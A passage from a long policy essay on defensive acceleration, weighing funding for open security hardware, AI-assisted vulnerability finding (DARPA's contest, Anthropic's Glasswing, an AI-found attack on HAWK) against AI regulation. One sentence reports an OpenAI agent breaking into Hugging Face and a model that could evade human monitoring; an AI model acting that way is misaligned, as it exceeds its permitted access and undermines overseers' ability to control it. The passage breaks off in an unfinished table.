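Companies that make their money from something else have been more dependable backers. Google sells laptops and cloud services, so it loses nothing if a rival copies its root of trust. The Stack reported that the chipmaker Nuvoton had begun producing OpenTitan chips for Google, which planned to put them in Chromebooks from late 2025. In May 2026 the industry body GlobalPlatform released Pavona, a collection of open security designs, with Meta and Qualcomm among the founding members. According to The Quantum Insider's *GlobalPlatform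 Launches Pavona* (2026), it includes two designs already prepared for one of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's most advanced processes. This approach solves the adoption problem, because Chromebook buyers get an open security chip without knowing it, but large companies still decide what to build, which falls short of the decentralization in d/acc.

### How Let's Encrypt spread

The nonprofit Let's Encrypt shows that a free security tool can reach almost everybody. Browsers will open an encrypted connection to a website only if it has a certificate, a file that confirms its identity. Until 2015 most website owners had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it, and many owners of small sites did not bother.

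Let's Encrypt made certificates free and removed nearly all the work of getting them. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value for the program to publish at a particular address on the site. If the value appears there, whoever runs the program controls the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate within seconds. The program later renews it automatically. An established certificate authority, IdenTrust, vouched for Let's Encrypt, so existing browsers accepted its certificates from the start.

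Josh Aas and colleagues reported in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that the certificate authority of that name had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 80% four years later. Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for this rise. Google began favouring encrypted sites in its search results in 2014, and from 2018 its Chrome browser labelled other sites "not secure". Hosting companies also switched on certificates for millions of customers who had not asked for them.

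So site owners had a reason to act and almost no work to do, and their visitors had to do nothing. By contrast, people have to buy, carry and learn to use the pocket device in the example. Each extra device also costs money to make, whereas one more certificate costs practically nothing. In 2019 Let's Encrypt ran on about $3.6 million a year. Signal, the encrypted messenger, expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025, largely for servers, phone-number checks and staff. At November's ether price, Buterin's fund could have paid for more than seven years of Let's Encrypt or less than seven months of Signal. The money will last longer if he chooses tools that run automatically.

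### Protecting one user or everybody

Even a widely used secure phone might do little against the disasters that AI safety donors fear. Its owner can still catch an engineered virus from another person, and a blackout affects every house on the grid, however secure the residents' devices are.

Buterin's answer is to secure common infrastructure. In his announcement, he called for technology to protect public environments as well as private lives, and the fund's scope includes operating systems and public health tools that whole populations depend on. As a hypothetical example of why this matters, suppose the electricity company has a 10% chance each year of a blackout caused by a break-in to its own devices, and a 1% chance of one caused through each of its 40 suppliers. If these risks are independent, the annual chance of at least one such blackout is about 40%. Making the company's own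 devices ten times safer reduces it only to about 34%. Improving a component that all the suppliers use, so that each supplier's risk falls by half, reduces it to about 26%, even with no change to the company's own devices.

The calculation also does not account for shared components failing together. Heartbleed exposed around half a million websites at once because they all used OpenSSL. A common stack would need better review than OpenSSL had. Formal verification is most valuable for this kind of shared code because the work of one proof benefits everybody who uses it.

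Power grids and hospitals also have different needs from the enthusiasts who buy a Precursor. They want certified products and a supplier that will still support them in ten years, so the fund may have to pay for certification and support contracts as well as chips. They also replace equipment slowly. If grid equipment lasts 20 years and operators buy only secure models from now on, three-quarters of it will still be the old kind in five years, which is too slow if dangerous AI is close. Until more of it is replaced, the grid's safety will depend mostly on finding and repairing flaws in the software it already runs, which AI can now speed up.

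## Large-scale funding for AI-assisted cyber defence

Repairing software that people already use avoids the main problem with Buterin's new devices, which is that people have to be persuaded to buy them. It is also the best-measured part of defensive technology, because a flaw is either fixed or not and several funders publish counts. The American government and the AI companies provide most of the money, and the sums are far larger than Buterin's fund.

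### From a flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw is useful to an attacker if it allows something the programmers did not intend, such as reading a server's memory by sending it a malformed message. Getting rid of one takes six steps:

1. A person or an AI model finds code that looks wrong, or an input that makes the program crash.
2. Someone confirms the flaw by reproducing it, checking that an attacker could reach it and judging how much damage it could do. Security workers call this triage.
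3. The finder privately reports it to the program's maintainers, who for open-source software are often volunteers.
4. The maintainers write a fix, or patch, and test that it breaks nothing else.
5. They release a new version.
6. Everyone who uses the program installs it.

Once attackers have found a flaw and worked out how to use it, they need only one system that nobody has updated. Suppose a hospital has 200 machines, each with a 99% chance of running the latest version. The chance that all of them are up to date is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance that at least one is still vulnerable. Releasing a patch can also help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), people who find flaws therefore usually keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about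 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 to see how many of these steps a machine could do alone. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, explains that teams used language models to build fully autonomous systems for finding and patching flaws in real open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in the code, so they knew how many there were to find. Scores depended mainly on producing good patches quickly and on analysing bug reports correctly.

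The table combines results from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The percentages are shares of all planted flaws.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

In the final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 planted flaws. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. They did less well on the 18 real flaws, producing 11 patches, all for programs written in Java. They produced no patches for the six real flaws in programs written in C, the language used for operating systems and much industrial software.

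DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but this is not the cost of repairing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could also be demonstrating that a flaw exists or assessing a bug report. The teams together spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models. That total comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched, which overstates what one defender would pay because several teams often worked on the same flaw. Even so, it is within the range that companies pay outsiders just for reporting a flaw, from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

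Developing the systems cost much more than running them. DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models. Finalists had to agree to release their systems as open source, which makes the contest a good example of d/acc, even though a defence agency paid for it. After the final, the organisers added $1.4 million, about a twentieth of the prize money, for integrating the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. The contest ended at the fourth step, since it did not require maintainers to accept patches or hospitals to install them.

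### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, tests the later steps on a much larger scale. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release publicly, so it gave defenders early access instead. Anthropic (2026) names founding partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

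About 50 organisations took part at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more in June, each of which had to meet security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the new organisations included power, water, health care and communications companies and, according to the Financial Times, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

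Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security, added in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that this fund also consists of credits. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it sets the model's price, which it listed as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

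The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with help from an older Claude model. Mozilla employs its own programmers and can send updates to users automatically, so it can get through all six steps quickly.

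Progress has been much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. The figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard, as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
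| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so not every report went through every stage. Anthropic acknowledges that a flaw may remain on users' machines after it is patched.

Critics count fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. The ledger's count is probably too low, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries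 in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish such an entry when a fix is ready. But Anthropic should be able to make its two records agree.

### Why the fixes lag

AI now finds software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that as of October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Reviewers at six outside firms have to reproduce each flaw and write a report, and a maintainer then has to understand it and change the code. In the first months, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

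The backlog is growing. In the roughly two months before 2 November, the number of candidates rose by about 11,800 and the number of patches on the dashboard by 208. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports they already have, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Not all those reports require a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By November he had assessed 25 of them, of which 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Claude also tends to overestimate severity. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings as serious.

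These results appear to conflict with Anthropic's statement that reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) partly explains the difference, since it counts a finding as confirmed even if it duplicates a known flaw or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 ledger entries as duplicates of its other findings. The percentage is therefore the share of checked findings that identified a real bug, which is a much lower standard than making anyone safer.

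The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withholds the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unpatched flaw would tell attackers where to look. Anthropic does publish a hash of each ledger entry, a short code computed from the details of the finding. Changing the details would change the code, so outsiders can eventually check that Anthropic did not invent or improve a finding after publishing the hash.

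VulnCheck also argues that the danger was overstated, because attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws it traced. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has an interest in the debate, but the number is informative. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers could use them, which is the project's purpose. Telling which explanation is right would require a comparison with attacks on similar flaws that nobody reported.

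The last step is slow as well. Infosecurity magazine reported in October that the ratings company Moody's had found exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, but many of those devices are routers, cars and industrial controllers whose manufacturers have to send out their own updates, if they still support the product.

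One way around the bottleneck is to remove code instead of repairing it. Anthropic had Claude search 25 open-source projects for features that gave attackers unnecessary openings, and it flagged 493 issues. The researcher Halvar Flake called this kind of attack surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works", as reported in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026). Switching off an unneeded feature also removes any undiscovered flaws in it. Maintainers still have to agree to each change, but one change can prevent many later reports.

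Another $35 million in model credits from donors will mostly produce more candidate vulnerabilities unless the credits go to writing and testing patches. Credits cannot pay maintainers' wages, so a much smaller sum in cash, spent on those wages or on sending updates to old devices, could easily prevent more attacks.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's report on a weakness in HAWK led to a complete fix within two months. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message or software update is genuine. A team that included Leo Ducas and other researchers in the Netherlands designed it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

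Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians already knew that an attacker could break a scheme built on such a lattice by efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry in it. The model found such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mainly helped manage the project.

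The attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that reduces the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger keys were still impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the promised security, and short keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

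This helped defence because nobody was using HAWK yet. The designers could remove the danger by withdrawing their proposal, so no one had to install a fix and attackers gained nothing by learning of the weakness. This protection was also very cheap, whereas replacing HAWK might have cost billions of dollars if the weakness had been found after ten years of use.

The same discovery could favour attackers if it affected deployed software. Suppose a power company's equipment accepted only updates signed with a broken scheme. An attacker who worked out the secret key could sign a malicious update, and the equipment would accept it. The company would have to install a new scheme in every device, perhaps using an update system it could no longer trust. The attacker would need only the published attack, or $100,000 and a similar model to find it again. Keeping the discovery secret would give the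 company some time, but perhaps not much. Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's software findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had probably found the same flaws.

Anthropic has no settled answer for this case and wants universities, governments and companies to work one out. Checking results will be a problem here too. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method. The model found the improvement in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be satisfied it was correct.

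### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend far more on defence than any d/acc donor. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, compares its AI resilience programme to the fire codes, hydrants and circuit breakers that made fire and electricity safer. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme, which covers four areas:

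- protection against engineered pandemics, including air cleaning, protective equipment and early detection;
- cyber defence, especially for organisations that cannot afford to buy it themselves;
- the safety of AI models, including independent evaluators;
- the effects of AI on young people.

The work on pandemics is close to what Buterin has funded through Balvi. The focus on poorer organisations also fills a gap, because large companies already have good reasons to protect themselves.

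The Foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion over a year across all its programmes, and $25 billion in later years on AI resilience and curing diseases combined. For AI resilience alone, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million in grants. An outside estimate puts its AI safety giving at $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025. The estimate assumes the Foundation had already paid out the $130 million and would give nearly as much again during the rest of the year.

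Zaremba promised to name the recipients soon. On 1 October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still presented his essay as the programme's latest news. There is no public figure for how much the Foundation has paid, or how much of that is for cyber defence. The $250 million is therefore better treated as a forecast than as money already in use.

OpenAI the company separately pledged $1 billion on 3 September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The money is for training, technical support, partnerships and subsidised access to OpenAI's cyber models for the people who protect essential services. As with Anthropic's credits, part of the pledge is a discount on the company's own products. The training and support may be more useful than discounted access to a small water company, which probably has nobody to act on a list of 500 flaws.

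### Whether companies pay for defence to avoid rules

Sceptics object that AI companies like to fund defences because defences don't restrict them. A company that pays to patch hospitals' software can keep training and selling models as before, and it gains customers among the defenders. The timing of OpenAI's pledge fits this suspicion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the pledge came less than two months after OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face, and as OpenAI launched a model that could sometimes evade human monitoring. OpenAI's president was also among the largest donors to the industry's election campaign for light regulation.

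The best reply is that a patch works regardless of why it was funded. Firefox users are safer because of 271 repairs, even if Anthropic wanted the publicity. The companies also have the strongest models, so no foundation could have bought the same results elsewhere in April. A company can also fund both defence and advocacy, as Anthropic did when it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI rules.

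There is little sign so far that the spending has persuaded legislators that rules are unnecessary, which would be a serious problem. The bills before Congress in December were tougher than those of the summer, even after OpenAI pledged its billion.

The reply is incomplete because better software protects people from criminals and from an AI that tries to spread through the internet, but has no effect on how a company trains or tests its models. Companies also have little reason to pay for outsiders who check their claims, as VulnCheck did with Glasswing. Donors independent of the companies can do more good in these areas than by adding to the credits.

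### What early access means for d/acc

Glasswing protects people by concentrating a powerful capability in one company, which decides who counts as a defender. Buterin worries most about small groups with that kind of power. In August, Anthropic began sharing the findings of its newer model, Mythos 5, with more defenders, but they cannot use the model directly. In October, it created three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. This works much like a licence, except that a company issues it and rejected applicants cannot appeal to a public agency.

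In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI borrows the term "defensive acceleration" for a programme that gives approved developers and American government partners access to a biology model. The programme includes defence and acceleration but, like Clifford's version of the idea, leaves out decentralization.

Anthropic had a strong reason to restrict access. In May it judged that no company had safeguards good enough to prevent misuse of such a model, so a public release would have helped attackers as soon as it helped defenders. The benefits also extend beyond those with access. When a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries that Anthropic would never admit to the programme. Organisations that have their own unusual software gain much less, because nobody with access is examining it.

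Early access helps defenders only while attackers lack a similar model, and Anthropic expected other companies to develop one soon. After seven months of Glasswing, about 4,500 reported flaws in open-source software still had no patch. Some of those reports are mistaken, but an attacker with an equally good model could find the real flaws. If defenders use early access mostly to find flaws rather than fix them, they could gain little extra protection.

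Anthropic and the firms it hired hold details of thousands of confirmed flaws, many of them unpatched, and storing these details is itself a danger. A thief could use them to attack unpatched systems, and a government might demand them for its own spies. The danger will shrink as maintainers fix the flaws, but it will grow if the models find new ones faster than maintainers can fix them.

DARPA's contest offers an alternative closer to d/acc, since anyone can download and run the winning systems. Attackers can use them too, at least to find flaws. Attackers gain much less from tools that test patches or install updates on old equipment, so donors can make those tools available to everyone without deciding who is a defender.

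## Where each side locates the other's error

Critics of d/acc expect the slow repairs under Project Glasswing to recur on a larger scale, and dangerous AI to arrive before most defences are finished. People who share Buterin's outlook think advocates of regulation are wrong to trust the governments that would write and enforce the rules.

### Whether defences can arrive in time

In January 2025 Buterin wrote that the most compelling objection to his first essay came from the AI safety community. As he summarized it, AI that matches human ability may be three years away and superintelligence another three, so society also needs laws that slow the dangerous technology, even if powerful people dislike them.

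Some of the evidence favours these critics. OpenTitan, the open security chip, took more than five years to reach commercial production, and grid operators keep equipment for decades. Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he gave some weight to timelines of five, 50 and 500 years, and wanted people to do work suited to each. He thought the slower projects also gave people campaigning for a delay a way to use the time they gained. A five-year pause that ends with the same unfiltered buildings and unpatched computers only delays the danger by five years.

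Buterin gave a bolder answer in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others, in which superhuman AI appears by 2027 and, in one ending, kills almost everybody in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors by then.

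This criticism of the story is fair, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Fitting filters in millions of buildings takes money, technicians and the consent of the owners, which attackers don't need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, raised a related doubt in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a LessWrong forum post. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage. One missing product is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a defence can be technically possible and still not get built.

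The objection about time also applies to regulation. California's legislature passed SB 1047 seven months after its introduction, but the governor vetoed it, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. But Buterin warned in 2024 that a government that regulates before the danger is clear may seem to have raised a false alarm and lose the public support it needs later. He saw merit in Britain's approach of building expertise first, although he admitted that nobody knew whether a clear warning would come.

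If powerful AI is three to five years away, the critics are right that donors cannot rely on new hardware and better buildings alone. Their argument is much weaker against repairing software, which can take only days. It also gives little reason to prefer advocacy in general, because a law that takes five years to pass could also come too late. Buterin now accepts the main point, writing that superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three and that slowing it down is still good.

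### Whether the centre can be trusted

In his 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin, Rob Wiblin suggested that the disagreement about AI might be driven more by trust in authority than by any technical question. Wiblin grew up in Australia with a government he found mostly benign, while Buterin comes from Russia. Buterin added that this distrust isn't limited to libertarians, since governments distrust each other too. He suggested that anyone content to see their own government control the most powerful AI imagine a major government chosen at random controlling it instead.

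Buterin's most specific complaint is that any government's safety rules would probably exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it, as the FRONTIER Act's exclusion of lawful federal activity suggests. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he also warned that a treaty with such an exemption might increase the danger by leaving the military as the only place where progress continued.

A rule that exempts armed forces can still reduce the total risk. Suppose companies account for 60% of the risk and armed forces for 40%. A rule that halves the companies' share and leaves the military's alone cuts the total by 30%. It does net harm only if it also raises the military risk by more than three-quarters, for example by driving the best researchers into secret programmes. Nobody knows the real shares, but Buterin's conclusion holds only if the increase in military risk outweighs the reduction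 in company risk, and he offers no evidence that it would.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust central control for other reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a powerful general-purpose technology that will spread slowly and stay under human control, and they regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as chip export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight releases. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit damage.

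Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if thousands of products depend on a few permitted models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, paying to patch a hospital's computers is easier to justify than licensing a model, because people can want a working hospital without believing in an AI catastrophe.

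*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, refines the argument. It says government action needs more justification the more it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper treats American chip controls as a modest step by this test, but it asks supporters of stronger measures where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers can travel. That is a reasonable question, and it is easier to answer for a bill than for an open letter, because a bill has to state its thresholds and penalties.

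Supporters of regulation can reply that central authority comes in milder forms than Buterin fears. Kokotajlo wants countries to govern advanced AI together, and says this would create a single dominant power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, answered that the Council is a discouraging example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Nuclear inspections are a better precedent. Buterin told Wiblin that they are intrusive but have worked out well and stayed narrowly focused on nuclear weapons, though he doubted that anyone could draw such a clear line for AI.

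Technology can also concentrate power when no regulator is involved. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that anyone may modify an open-source browser but hardly anyone has the skill or time. Most people accept what the toolmakers give them. Even if open defensive tools were widespread, users could therefore still depend on a few engineers, though they could switch to a rival version if those engineers abused their position.

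Distrust of centralised power is a good reason to oppose discretion exercised in secret, military exemptions and rules that only a few companies can satisfy, but not to oppose outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which give the public more power over AI companies. Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor support requiring companies to be more transparent, so their objection does not apply to much of what advocates work for.

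### Whether defence can keep up with attack

Defensive technology is a good investment only if spending more on it makes people safer even as attackers spend more too. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this in 2019. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their finding that, in computer security, extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

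For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good tools, so each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*. Attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders don't patch. If defenders patch everything they find, the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). The last column assumes that defenders patch only 12% of what they find, roughly the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched under Glasswing by November.

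| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | Usable flaws if they patch 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

Better tools make matters worse at first and much better later, but the later improvement reaches only defenders who patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* likewise notes that the result assumes companies invest in defence. Leading technology companies do, but a school or small hospital may not, in which case each improvement in the tools mainly helps attackers. Donors can therefore do the most good by helping organisations like these through the stage when better tools make matters worse.

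Some defences may also lose value as they spread. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the AI arms race in security, in which attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to erode the protection that defenders' AI provides. As defenders install more AI, attackers gain more from learning to defeat it, so an early advantage for defence can shrink. This probably applies more to a program that spots suspicious messages than to a patch, because attackers can practise against the program until a message gets through, whereas a patch removes the flaw they would exploit.

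Biological attacks are harder to defend against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives one reason, which is that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. In that case, giving defenders the best AI doesn't remove the attackers' advantage.

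Buterin is more hopeful because most of the defences he likes don't depend on finding a cure. *My response to AI 2027* estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, which multiply to 18. He concludes that a reduction of ten to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. This is true only near the top of his range, because one measles case infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A tenfold cut would leave 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease would still spread. An engineered virus could be worse. Even so, a tenfold cut would save many lives, because slower spread gives people time to respond.

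Attackers also have to get materials, use specialised equipment and learn skills that no manual teaches. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to screen orders of synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not AI is involved. These measures are both defences and rules, so the line between the two kinds of spending is less clear than donors' arguments suggest.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a radical case against relying on defence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. No shield would protect a city from such a bomb, and it would take very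 few people to use it.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually produce technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world changes fundamentally. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade. He supports differential technology development, the idea behind d/acc, but points out that it cannot solve the problem if attack keeps a permanent advantage. The remaining remedies are surveillance good enough to stop almost any individual from causing such destruction, and a world authority able to settle the most serious conflicts between states.

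Nielsen accepted the objection. He thought d/acc was very sensible in a friendly world but only a good start in a vulnerable one, where the only sensible protection he could see was never learning the recipe. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system and turn it against people. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible.

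Bostrom's argument is sound, but it shows only that nobody can promise a defence against every possible invention. He treats the hypothesis itself as an open question. The argument also weakens the case for ordinary regulation just as much. Suppose 1,000 people wanted to use a weapon of this kind, and the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them. The chance of stopping them all would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. No AI bill before Congress would provide anything close to that level of control. A donor who believes black balls exist therefore has a reason to prevent the most dangerous research, but not a general reason to prefer licences for AI companies to air filters.

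For all lesser dangers, it may not matter much whether attackers or defenders have the advantage today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the aim is to move the balance towards defence wherever it now stands. It also notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to the chance of an attack, the damage, or the cost to either side.

### Whether rules or tools last longer

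The Biden administration's reporting requirement for large training runs lasted 15 months, until President Trump revoked it. Other rules remain in force but stop working, because the industry has captured the regulator or because technology has moved past the rule's threshold. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe how falling costs make thresholds outdated. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed level of ability therefore has to cover more and more people, and might one day have to cover individuals at home.

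Bernardi and colleagues conclude that societies should also adapt to AI whose spread they cannot prevent. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against an attack on a power grid, avoidance might mean agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, so that fewer people try. Defence might mean AI tools that block the intrusion, and remedy might mean spare equipment and a plan for rapid repairs. Bernardi and colleagues still want controls at the source and see adaptation as a complement to them, just as countries cut emissions and also build flood defences. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

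Kapoor and Narayanan are more pessimistic about those controls. Since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, they think restrictions on access can gain a few months at most. They accept that this may be worthwhile in the short run, because defenders can use the time. But a country that relied on restrictions would be badly exposed if a single breakthrough made training cheap. They also point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

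Some restrictions avoid this failure. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded petrol, DDT and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as technologies that people largely gave up, even when the industries behind them were very profitable. In those cases, people could measure the harm and manufacturers found substitutes. Neither is true yet of frontier AI models, so a rule restricting them may be less likely to survive a change of government than a ban on leaded petrol was.

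Defensive tools also need upkeep, which markets tend to underfund. Nielsen observed that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he found no explanation in Buterin's essay of how to make safety more profitable. Government money would help, but securing it requires the same political effort as passing a regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan think American governments have neglected resilience because it needs new laws, new budgets and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

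Neither approach is generally more durable. Defences are most likely to last when they work automatically and large companies have their own reasons to maintain them, as with encrypted web connections. For others, such as clean air in schools, a law may be the best way to maintain them, because it makes somebody responsible for the filters after the donor leaves.

### A two-factor model of the choice

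One calculation can combine the arguments about time and durability. If there is a 10% chance in any year that an attacker gets a dangerous capability, and a 50% chance that defences then fail, the annual risk of a disaster is 10% × 50% = 5%. A rule that halves the chance of an attacker getting the capability reduces the risk to 5% × 50% = 2.5%. Hardening that halves the chance of defences failing also reduces it to 10% × 25% = 2.5%. Doing both reduces it to 5% × 25% = 1.25%.

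If the measures are equally effective, the result depends on when each starts and how long it lasts. The annual risks add up to 50% over ten years if nobody does anything, and each year of protection from one measure takes off 2.5 points. The last column gives the chance of at least one disaster, which is lower than the sum because some ten-year periods would have more than one.

| Measure | Sum of annual risks | Chance of at least one disaster |
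|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
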